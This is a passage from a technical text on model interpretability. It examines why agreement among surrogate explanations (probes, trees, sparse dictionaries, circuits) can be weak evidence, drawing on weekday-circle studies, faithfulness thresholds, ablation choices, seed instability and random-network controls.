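All three surrogates fit perfectly, and all three suggest that the layer holds seven separate on-off features. None of them includes the rule that rotation adds days, or even depends on the order of the days. They would fit just as well if the network had shuffled the days around the circle, although rotation would then no longer add days.

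The dictionary's sparsity penalty contributes to this result. Two coordinates can describe any point on the circle, but both are nonzero for six of the seven days. With seven directions, only one latent is active at a time, so training favors the seven directions.

A linear model can still represent the rule if it describes the plane as a whole. For example, one that predicts the activations after the shift from the activations before it, instead of predicting a label, would have the rotation matrix as its weights.

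### An intervention on the angle

A second network could store the same seven points but work differently, by finding the stored point nearest to the current activations and looking up the answer in a table with 49 entries. The two networks give the same answers to all 49 questions, and the three surrogates are identical for both. Replacing Monday's point with Tuesday's doesn't distinguish the networks either, since both then answer as if the question had been about Tuesday.

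Points between the days do distinguish the rotating network from the lookup network. If the experimenter turns Monday's point 20° toward Tuesday and asks for two days later, the rotating network's output lands 20° past Wednesday. If that network scores each day by a dot product, Wednesday's score falls from 1 to 0.94 and Thursday's rises from 0.62 to 0.85. The lookup network's output doesn't change until the point passes the halfway mark at 25.7°, when it jumps to Thursday. The experimenter has to record the scores, because the top answer switches at the halfway mark in both networks.

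### Day circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped sparse dictionary latents with similar directions before interpreting them. When they rebuilt the activations from one group alone, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. The dictionaries had preserved the circle, but it became visible only when the unit was a group of latents.

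They also proposed a test for whether a feature with several dimensions can be broken into simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The day circle scored well on approximate versions of this test. But a circle can exist without being useful to the model. GPT-2 has one and answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B and 29 for Llama 3 8B.

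To test whether the two better models use the circle, Engels and colleagues moved a day's activations to another day's position on it and set everything else in the layer to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. In Mistral they also tried positions throughout the disk, and the top answer depended on the angle. They recorded only the top answer, so a lookup network could have produced a similar pattern.

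In later work on a related model, Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that it adds ordinary numbers first instead of rotating along the calendar circle (*Arithmetic in the Wild*). Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its internal state from a month question into an unrelated addition problem, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21, led to different numbers. Rotation along a circle of twelve months can't explain this, because 9 and 21 are the same point on it.

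The model does represent the sum on circles, but their periods are 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. The calendar circle appears at the end of the question only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has combined the two numbers around layer 18. This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' finding that changing a day's position on the circle changes the answer, because that would happen as long as the model gets the day from that position, whatever it computes next.

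Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran the test between the days on the same model. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved the activations along it in equal steps. At layer 2, steps near a day had little effect on later layers, while steps between days had a large effect, as in the lookup network. At layer 28, close to the output, the effect was smoother. Earlier researchers had steered at that layer and reported smooth changes, so their result may reflect the choice of layer.

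They also tested whether the positions between days represent anything. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the day's position by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighboring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", mostly moved the activations toward the center of the circle rather than along it from one day to the other.

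So the three surrogates in the worked example may have been nearly right about the early layers of a real model, where the days behave like seven discrete states. Their agreement would not have shown this, since they would also have agreed about a continuous circle. The evidence from the intervention is limited too. Gupta and colleagues found that the model's scores for weekday names account for much of the stepwise pattern, and they point out that weekdays are discrete to begin with, so a concept such as color might behave differently.

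*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a study of five dictionary designs, provides a real case that comes close to the worked example. Bhalla and colleagues fitted dictionaries to layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found latents that each responded mainly to one day of the week. For years, the latents had smooth, overlapping ranges, and some were active once every ten years. They conclude that latents often cover a curved structure in patches, and that researchers should treat the whole structure as the unit. The weekday latents alone can't show whether they are patches of a continuous circle or seven separate states. That takes an intervention, and the one at layer 2 favors separate states.

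### Decomposing the weights instead

The choice of unit can change even the number of parts that an analysis finds. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, studied a small network that computes

$$\hat x=\max(0,\;W^\top I\,W x+b).$$

The matrix $W$ compresses five input features into two activations. The identity matrix $I$ leaves the two activations unchanged, and $W^\top$ expands them back to five. Only a few features are present in each training input.

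Their method is a parameter decomposition whose pieces must add up to the original matrix. The pieces are also trained so that each input needs as few of them as possible. To check which pieces an input needs, the method shrinks the others by random amounts and compares the output with the original network's. With 20 pieces available for each matrix, it used five for $W$ (one for each input feature) and two for the identity, and left the rest close to zero.

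A transcoder can itself be rewritten as a sum of pieces but, like other dictionaries of activations, it can keep splitting the same computation. For an identity matrix acting on five input features, it might have five latents, one for each feature. With fifteen, it could add one for each pair of features, so that a common pair needs one active latent instead of two. With even more, it could add separate latents for different proportions within a pair. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this can go on indefinitely when the layer is a linear map, although they didn't train transcoders on their network to show it. Extra pieces would not help their own method in this way, because its pieces must still add up to the identity matrix.

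Several transcoders would all represent the middle of this network as handling separate features. The weights suggest a single operation, since nearly every input needs both pieces of the decomposed matrix. Both accounts can be useful, because the latents describe which combinations pass through the matrix and the pieces describe what the matrix does to them. But only the weights show that the matrix treats all combinations alike. In the weekday network, decomposing the matrix that moves each day two days ahead would also give two pieces that together form one rotation, but it would not show which points stand for which days.

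The weight decomposition has an ambiguity of its own. For any two perpendicular directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ of length one in the plane,

$$I=u_1u_1^\top+u_2u_2^\top,$$

so the individual pieces are arbitrary and only their number and their sum mean anything. Bushnaq and colleagues also chose networks whose workings they knew in advance. On a large model, they would have to discover which pieces belong together.

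### Geometry built into the encoder

Even among dictionaries of activations, the form of the encoder affects which directions appear. Most designs assume the linear representation hypothesis, which Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) state in *From Flat to Hierarchical* as $x=Dz$, where $x$ is the activation vector, the columns of $D$ are directions of length one, and $z$ holds the latents. The hypothesis requires that there are many more directions than $x$ has entries, that only a few latents are nonzero at a time, and that the directions are nearly orthogonal, meaning that $|D_i\cdot D_j|$ is small for every pair.

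A standard encoder favors near-orthogonal directions because it computes all latents at once. Suppose the activations equal one direction exactly, and a second direction has a dot product of 0.6 with it. An encoder that only takes dot products gives the two latents values of 1 and 0.6. If both stay active, the decoder adds an unwanted contribution from the second direction. Training can reduce this error by moving the directions apart.

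Costa and colleagues built an encoder on matching pursuit, an older algorithm. It selects the direction that best matches the activations, subtracts that direction's contribution, and then looks for the best match to what is left. In the example, nothing is left after the first subtraction, so the second latent stays at zero despite the overlap.

They compared this design with standard ones on four vision models. They measured overlap as the largest sum of absolute dot products between one direction and a group of others. Matching pursuit gave dictionaries with more overlap overall but less among latents that were active together. It also explained more of the variance with the same number of active latents. Near-orthogonal features in several standard dictionaries are therefore weak evidence that the network's own features are nearly orthogonal.

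In an artificial dataset with a known hierarchy of 20 concepts, standard designs did not clearly separate broad concepts from the narrower ones under them. Matching pursuit recovered both levels when related concepts overlapped moderately but failed when they overlapped strongly. It also has a built-in bias, because whatever remains after each step is orthogonal to the direction just chosen. Costa and colleagues don't claim that it is the better design in general. Directions in standard dictionaries tend to be nearly orthogonal, but not always, since Engels and colleagues found groups of latents with similar directions in such dictionaries.

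Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out what three common designs assume about the concepts in a layer.

| Design | When a latent is active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Its weighted sum is above zero | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Its weighted sum is above a learned threshold | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
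| TopK | Its weighted sum is among the $k$ largest | Concepts differ by angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

They start from the region of activation space in which a latent is active. With ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A latent can respond to one concept and nothing else only if the concept fits into such a region. With TopK, the latents compete to be active, which allows more varied regions. But the number of active latents is fixed, so concepts that need different numbers of latents can't all get the right number.

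Hindupur and colleagues list circular features such as weekdays among the concepts that violate these assumptions. In the worked example, a flat boundary can separate one day from the other six, as the probes did, but it can't separate the whole circle from activations at its center. In experiments with artificial data and with activations from real models, they found that the designs missed concepts that violated the designs' assumptions. They also built their own design for such concepts, and it recovered some of them.

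Agreement between a ReLU dictionary and a JumpReLU dictionary is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either one and a TopK dictionary. Even agreement among all three doesn't test whether directions are the right unit, because each dictionary rebuilds activations by adding up directions.

### The case for directions

Defenders of directions have gone beyond pointing to good reconstructions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. A model's representation of an input $x$ is

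$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

where each $a_i$ is a direction, each $z_i(x)$ is zero or positive, and at most $K$ of them are nonzero. They also require that the directions be distinct enough to recover the $z_i(x)$ from $f(x)$.

Peng and colleagues prove that this description is unique in a strong sense if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. No other dictionary that meets the same requirements can describe every representation exactly with fewer than $K$ active features per input. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions would need at least $2K$ active features for some inputs. So the objection that any choice of directions is arbitrary fails, but only for a model that fits the hypothesis. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove such features exist.

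The paper also tests its theory's prediction that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should recover the most common ones, as long as it has a suitable number of active latents. The tests used dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors.

- Features in small dictionaries should reappear in larger ones. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger size.
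- Dictionaries fitted on different data should share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of datasets. For principal component analysis, which also finds directions but without sparsity, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%.
- Large dictionaries should contain both broad and narrow features. In three hierarchies, including geography and animal species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes. Some broad features disappeared as dictionaries grew and then returned.

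The return of broad features is the most impressive result, because many researchers expected features to keep splitting as dictionaries grew. The comparison with principal component analysis also shows that a search for directions doesn't automatically find the same ones everywhere. However, all the tests used sparse autoencoders. The weekday network adds by rotation, yet sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries and new data would also keep finding the same seven latents in it, as long as the data included all seven days. Persistent latents are therefore consistent with both accounts of such a concept.

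Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, address a more basic problem, that repeated training can give different dictionaries. They call a design identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and latents, apart from their order and sign. They prove that even a perfectly stable set of directions doesn't guarantee stable latents, because two encoders can rebuild the same activations equally well from different combinations. To rule this out, they use a condition on the dictionary $D$:

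$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

With a small $\delta$, no combination of latents can nearly cancel out, so different combinations give clearly different activations. Checking every combination would take far too long, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for latents active on at least one of two observed inputs, and they show that this is enough for nearly stable latents. Two modified designs were more stable than a standard TopK autoencoder and had lower reconstruction error.

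Nelson and colleagues present this kind of stability as a prerequisite for finding a network's true concepts, but they don't claim it proves that anyone has found them. They describe the activations as curved surfaces that a sparse autoencoder approximates with flat patches. Two training runs could agree on every patch even if the curved surfaces described the network better.

Tests in which another unit could outperform directions would provide stronger support for directions. Researchers could fit one surrogate made of separate directions and another that allows planes or curved structures, with the same number of adjustable parameters. They could then test how well each predicts the network's behavior when they change its activations to values that neither surrogate was fitted on. If directions are the right unit, the first surrogate should predict at least as well as the second, including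 for concepts such as years and colors, where planes or curved structures are most plausible.

Agreement with analyses in other units would also help. In the small network with the identity matrix, the pieces of $W$ matched the directions of the five input features, although the method started from the weights. But each piece reads along a single direction, so the method shares part of the assumption. The evidence for decimal addition in Llama-3.1-8B is more varied. Feucht and colleagues copied whole subspaces of up to 16 dimensions between questions, steered the model along directions learned from plain addition, and identified 28 neurons that compute the sum. The steering worked only after they made the added signal ten times as strong as the natural one, which suggests that the model uses more than those directions.

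## What if every surrogate was accepted by the same faithfulness score?

Surrogates with different inputs and units can still have passed the same test. Analysts usually compare only surrogates that reach some level of faithfulness, such as 99% of the variance explained. Anything in the network that contributes less than 1% to that score can be missing from every surrogate they compare.

### A rare input

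Take a network that computes

$$f(x_1,r)=x_1+10r.$$

The feature $x_1$ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The feature $r$ is independent of $x_1$ and equals 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. The network has two hidden neurons, with activations $x_1$ and $10r$. Unlike the silent neuron in the earlier example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the second neuron is active on some of the fitting inputs, so the data contain evidence of it.

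The variance of $x_1$ is 1.25, and the variance of $10r$ is about $100\times0.0001=0.01$. A surrogate that ignores $r$ but is otherwise perfect therefore explains

$$1-\frac{0.01}{1.26}=99.2\%$$

of the variance in the output. Suppose the analysts require 99% and take the simplest surrogate in each family that reaches it.

- The linear model has a single weight, on $x_1$.
- The tree has four leaves, and all its tests are on $x_1$. No tree with three leaves explains more than about 89%.
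- The dictionary has one direction, for the neuron that carries $x_1$.

All three surrogates support the claim that $r$ doesn't matter to the network, even though $r$ raises the output by 10, more than three times as much as $x_1$ ever does. Among a million loan applicants, a hundred would have a score that none of the surrogates comes close to.

The Rashomon set at this tolerance also contains surrogates that use $r$, including a perfect linear model with two weights, but the analysts discard them because they prefer simple surrogates. More data of the same kind wouldn't change this, since $r$ would still be 1 on one input in 10,000.

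A bar of 99.5% would exclude every surrogate that ignores $r$, but surrogates that omit even rarer effects could still pass. A feature that is present with probability $p$ and adds $c$ to the output contributes $c^2p(1-p)$ to the variance. At the 99% bar, the simplest surrogates can omit an effect of up to 11 if it occurs once in 10,000 inputs, and up to 112 if it occurs once in a million.

A surrogate can miss a language model's mistakes in much the same way. In indirect object identification, a task researchers often study, the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store, and John bought flowers for" with "Mary". A circuit for this task is a small part of the network that gives nearly the same output when researchers replace the activations everywhere else. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested a circuit found by ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections that hardly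 affect the output. The circuit reproduced only 9.3% of the model's errors. When the errors received half the total weight in the search, the share rose to 37.0%, so the usual average was only part of the reason the circuit had missed them.

The faithfulness score required for acceptance can also determine what researchers agree on. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counted the connections a circuit needs for the same task in two versions of a language model, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, which makes a model more robust to manipulated inputs.

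| Faithfulness required | Connections, standard version | Connections, robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Teams that all required 70% faithfulness would agree that the standard version is simpler, while teams that all required 95% would agree on the opposite. The paper doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, which removes the reversal, but the choice of threshold still determines whether the two versions tie or differ eightfold.

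### Faithful to the network or to the world

A high score can also tempt people to claim more than it measures. *Faithful to What?* defines a linearity score, which is the share of variance in a network's output $f(x)$ that the best linear surrogate $g(x)$ explains:

$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

The paper compared a small network trained to predict medical insurance costs with the surrogate and with a plain linear model fitted directly to the costs.

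| Predictions | Compared with | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | The network's output | 0.92 |
| Network | Actual costs | 0.87 |
| Plain linear model | Actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | Actual costs | 0.67 |

Only the first number measures faithfulness. The other three measure accuracy, and the surrogate's is the lowest, although it matches the network closely. This doesn't count against claims about the network. But the bank can't use surrogates with high faithfulness to learn whether people with low incomes really default more often, even if many surrogates agree that the network gives such people low scores.

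The paper attributes the network's advantage to parts of its function that the surrogate can't represent. That explains why the surrogate is less accurate than the network, but not why it is less accurate than the plain linear model. If the network had learned the average cost for every kind of customer exactly, the surrogate and the plain linear model would be identical with unlimited data, because least squares gives the same result for the costs as for their averages. The gap between 0.67 and 0.78 must therefore come from errors in the network, or from the limited data and how the models were fitted.

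For California house prices, the network learned only from the middle 80% of incomes. The linearity score, which measures the surrogate's faithfulness to the network, was about 0.65 both in that range and among the highest incomes, which were new to the network. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error on actual prices was 0.199 larger than the network's. Among the highest incomes, it was 0.086 smaller, because the network had become much less accurate.

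In the lowest tenth of incomes, the linearity score dropped to 0.289, and the paper concludes that the network is highly nonlinear there. But the score divides the surrogate's error by the variance of the network's output, so it would also drop if the outputs in that group were close together. In either case, a single score over all incomes gives that group little weight, so surrogates from several families could pass while describing it badly.

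### The same circuit under different tests

Two researchers can use the same name for a score and still test different things. Scoring a circuit requires replacing the activations outside it, called ablation, and there are many ways to do this. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the ablation method for a well-known indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2. They measured faithfulness as the margin by which the circuit's output favors the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's margin.

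Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, reported a score of 87%. Replacing activations along single connections, instead of whole components, gave much higher scores. In the version that best fits the original description of the circuit, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when the replacement activations came from another input instead of an average over many inputs, and lower again when the ablation covered every word position. Some reasonable combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

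Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives a score of 80%, while averaging the two percentages gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of difference in real data. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts even when the average was good, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

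The clearest example uses a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program instead of training it, so its workings were known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries information about positions that the program needs, and this information is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroys the information.

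Three automatic methods for finding circuits all relied on the first kind of replacement, exactly or approximately. Earlier researchers had judged them against a circuit defined with zeros, so all three seemed to make mistakes. But all three can perfectly recover the circuit defined with their own kind of ablation. They all leave out the connection, which is correct if the question is what varies between inputs. It would be wrong to conclude from their agreement that the network doesn't use the connection, and a fourth method with the same ablation would leave it out too.

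Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments exactly, but the same problem appears in later papers. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), good scores were easier to reach when activations were replaced with those from another input than when they were replaced with averages, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying as explanations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores circuits on variants of the prompts used to find them and also reports values above 1 and below 0. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of the same attention heads under three interventions instead of assuming that one circuit is right for all of them.

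### Good scores from different latents

Fixing both the score and the data may still not determine a single explanation. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries with different random seeds shared only 30% of their latents, though their definition of sharing was strict. They paired the latents of the two dictionaries twice, once to maximize the similarity of the encoder directions and once to maximize that of the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

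The 30% was for dictionaries on Llama 3 8B. The share was 42% for dictionaries a quarter as large on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and someone who saw only that dictionary would have had little reason to doubt it. Standard ReLU dictionaries were more stable than TopK ones, so the amount of disagreement depends on the design.

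In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent from one dictionary reappears in the others. Most latents reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of word fragments on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and often responded to superficial patterns such as a particular string of letters. Removing unstable latents barely reduced the variance explained, while removing a quarter as many stable ones reduced it much more.

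This resembles the example with $r$. Training does little to determine latents that contribute little to the score, so each seed can settle on different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different dictionaries lie in much the same subspace, so the dictionaries partly describe the same region with different directions. The researchers conclude that the unstable latents have little effect on the model, but they measured this effect using averages over text. A latent that matters a great deal in a few rare cases would also have a small average effect.

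*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* used the same strict definition of a match to compare Gemma 2 2B dictionaries fitted on less data with one fitted on 500 million tokens. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary, but most latents had no strict match.

| Tokens | Latents shared, ReLU design | Latents shared, BatchTopK design |
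|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

We shouldn't expect these figures to reach 100%, given how much dictionaries differ with the seed alone. Several other scores, such as how well a short description predicts when a latent is active, didn't improve steadily with more data and were sometimes better with less. Looser definitions of a match can also mislead. For the BatchTopK dictionary fitted on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on the partner for 67% of latents, but only 2.2% passed the strict test. In one moderately similar ReLU pair, the latent from the smaller dataset responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

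The bank's analysts therefore can't assume that dictionaries with the same score provide the same evidence. Whether a dictionary has a latent for low income may depend on the seed, so another dictionary with that score might not support the claim.

### Agreement as a training target

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks on three datasets using a score that penalized disagreement between two attribution methods, Vanilla Gradients and Integrated Gradients. Vanilla Gradients takes the slope at the input, while Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a path to it. In a linear network the slope is the same everywhere, so making a network more linear is one way to increase agreement between the methods.

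On new inputs from the California housing data, the two methods ordered 96% of feature pairs the same way, up from 87% with normal training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the penalty, agreement rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The networks also became more nearly linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues took flat slices through the input space and fitted a linear model to the network's output on each, and the error of the fit fell as the penalty grew.

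Linearity can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary penalty on large weights also made the networks more nearly linear but had almost no effect on agreement. The explanations didn't become meaningless either. When the researchers added random features to the electricity data, LIME placed one of them among the five most important for 11.8% of inputs with normal training and 9.1% with the agreement penalty. The methods may well be right about the new networks, and there could simply be less for them to disagree about.

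But the agreement is now much weaker evidence that the surrogates are right. Training for agreement makes agreement more likely whether or not their claim is true, and as both probabilities approach 1, so does the likelihood ratio. An intervention on the new network could still provide evidence, because the training didn't select for the intervention's result. The agreement also provides little evidence about the network the bank would have had without the penalty, since the training changed the network as well as its explanations.

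Analysts can select for agreement without changing the network. Suppose a dictionary supports the claim about income with the probabilities from the earlier calculation, 90% if it is true and 20% if it is false, for a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Now suppose the analysts train ten dictionaries with different seeds and report one that agrees with the tree. If the seeds err independently, at least one dictionary will support a true claim almost certainly and a false one with probability

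$$1-0.8^{10}=0.89.$$

The ratio falls to 1.12, so the reported agreement is almost worthless, even though nothing about the chosen dictionary has changed.

### Other scores

If one score hides things, another might reveal them. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose to rebuild the network's predictions from the explanation alone. Each explanation becomes a set of curves $c_j$, one for each feature, that show how the prediction changes with the feature's value. The rebuilt predictor adds them up:

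$$g(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j c_j(x_j).$$

Only the constant $\alpha_0$ is adjusted, to match the average prediction, so a flexible model can't make up for a poor explanation. The score is the share of variance in the original model's predictions that $g$ explains on new data. Over 13 real datasets and four types of model, including neural networks, SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME 0.540. Much of LIME's deficit arose because its curves tend to be too flat. When Selbæk and Hammer allowed each curve to be stretched, LIME's score rose to 0.762 and SHAP's to 0.823.

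They also tested the scores themselves. They damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling each curve's values, then measured how often a score rated the intact explanation higher, with 0.5 expected by chance.

| Score | What it measures | Correct with mild noise | Correct with shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether replacing features changes the output as the explanation implies | 0.94 | 1.00 |
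| Rebuilt predictor | Whether the curves reproduce the predictions | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Max-sensitivity | Whether the explanation stays stable when the input shifts slightly | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity | Whether the explanation predicts the effect of small random changes | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Sparseness | Whether a few features have most of the importance | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | How widely importance is spread over features | 0.34 | 0.28 |

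Sparseness and complexity usually gave the damaged explanation the better score, because noise can concentrate importance on a few features. Surrogates that passed one of these tests could all be short and wrong. Max-sensitivity did well, but it measures stability, and a smooth curve can be stable and still wrong. As Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge, the comparison also somewhat favors the new score, since they damaged the curves it is computed from.

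The rebuilt predictor only adds up the effects of single features, so describing an interaction doesn't raise an explanation's score. Its ranking of methods also depends on the data. When the features were independent, SHAP scored slightly below partial dependence, a method that sets a feature to each value in turn and averages the predictions. On the real datasets, where features were correlated, SHAP led by 0.096.

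The new score still averages over inputs, so in the example with $r$, an explanation with a correct curve for $x_1$ and none for $r$ would again score 99.2%. A score based on the largest error would reveal the omission only if the test data included an input with $r=1$. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 9.5% chance of containing one, so surrogates that omit $r$ would usually all pass if they were tested on the same sample.

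## Would the surrogates also agree about a network that had learned nothing?

The bank's analysts can use a negative control to measure how much agreement to expect without training, which they could still not know after varying the inputs, the units and the score. They take a network with the same layers as the loan network but random weights, and fit every surrogate to it exactly as before. They can then attribute to training only the agreement above the level they find in the random network.

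Surrogates can agree about a random network and be right. Suppose the application form gives income in dollars and employment in years, and nobody rescales them. A random weight on income then changes the activations thousands of times more than a similar weight on employment, so the random network's score depends almost entirely on income. All three surrogates will correctly show that income matters most. But this is true of nearly any network with these inputs, so it isn't evidence of what the bank's network learned from past loans. The claim that a lower income lowers the score is slightly better evidence, since it should hold in only about half of the random networks. A sharp drop in the score below an income of 30,000 would be stronger evidence, because it would be rare in random networks.

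### The random BERT experiment

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running many tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and looked for signs of whether each review was positive. Several principal components of its layers' activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for multiple tests should remove these correlations, but a simple probe on the activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

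A probe can learn which words go with good reviews even if BERT itself is untrained. A BERT with random weights still gives each word its own fixed vector, and some of the difference between "wonderful" and "awful" remains after the random layers.

The paper therefore compares the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. Let $T$ be the result for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_b$ the result for random network $b$ out of $B$. The p-value is

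$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

If the trained network were no different from the $B$ random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ networks. The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

With 100 random networks and 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT detected sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The gap grew in the later layers, so the trained model may hold more information about sentiment than this test could show. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

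A third test used the language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The last trained layers explained far more than the random ones. So the model's layers do learn something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

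Each of these tests covers one method. To test agreement, the analysts can let $T$ be the correlation between the tree's and the linear model's feature rankings, and refit both surrogates to every random network. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

### Milder controls

A network with random weights differs from a trained one in almost every way, so it is an easy baseline to beat. *Dead Salmons* lists controls that change less, several of which need at most one run through the network. Each can reveal a different source of agreement.

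| Control | What it leaves unchanged | What could explain agreement that survives it |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Inputs and architecture | Patterns in the shared inputs, or a faithfulness metric that is too easy to pass |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The word vectors as well | Information already in the word vectors |
| One reinitialized block of layers | The rest of the network | Computation outside that block |
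| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | An arbitrary choice of neurons as the shared unit |
| Shuffled labels | Inputs and activations | Surrogates flexible enough to fit anything |
| Partly trained network | Whatever the network learned early | Simple patterns in the shared inputs |

The rotation replaces each neuron with a mixture of all the neurons in the layer. A tree that tests single neurons has to change, so if its claims are just as convincing afterward, those neurons were not special. Similarly, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT produced as many patterns as neurons did. A linear probe, however, can rotate its weights along with the activations, since $w\cdot h=(Rw)\cdot(Rh)$ for any rotation $R$. The rotation therefore leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged whatever the network has learned, and a dictionary's directions can rotate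 in the same way. This control therefore can't test whether agreement between a probe and a dictionary depends on what the network has learned.

None of these controls addresses the analysts' main worry, that income and years in employment rise together in their applications. To test for this, they need a network that does the same job but is known to ignore income. They could train one without the income column and then fit the surrogates to it with the column put back. If the surrogates still agree that income matters, the correlation is responsible for their agreement.

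### Saliency maps

Negative controls became prominent in this field through saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, layer by layer until the whole network was random, or in a single layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also used networks trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data. Both methods had scored well on other measures. If two such methods agree about a trained classifier, their agreement is no evidence about what it learned.

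*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight saliency methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified passes the test, meaning its maps change when the network's weights are randomized. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradients by discarding negative values as it works back through the layers.

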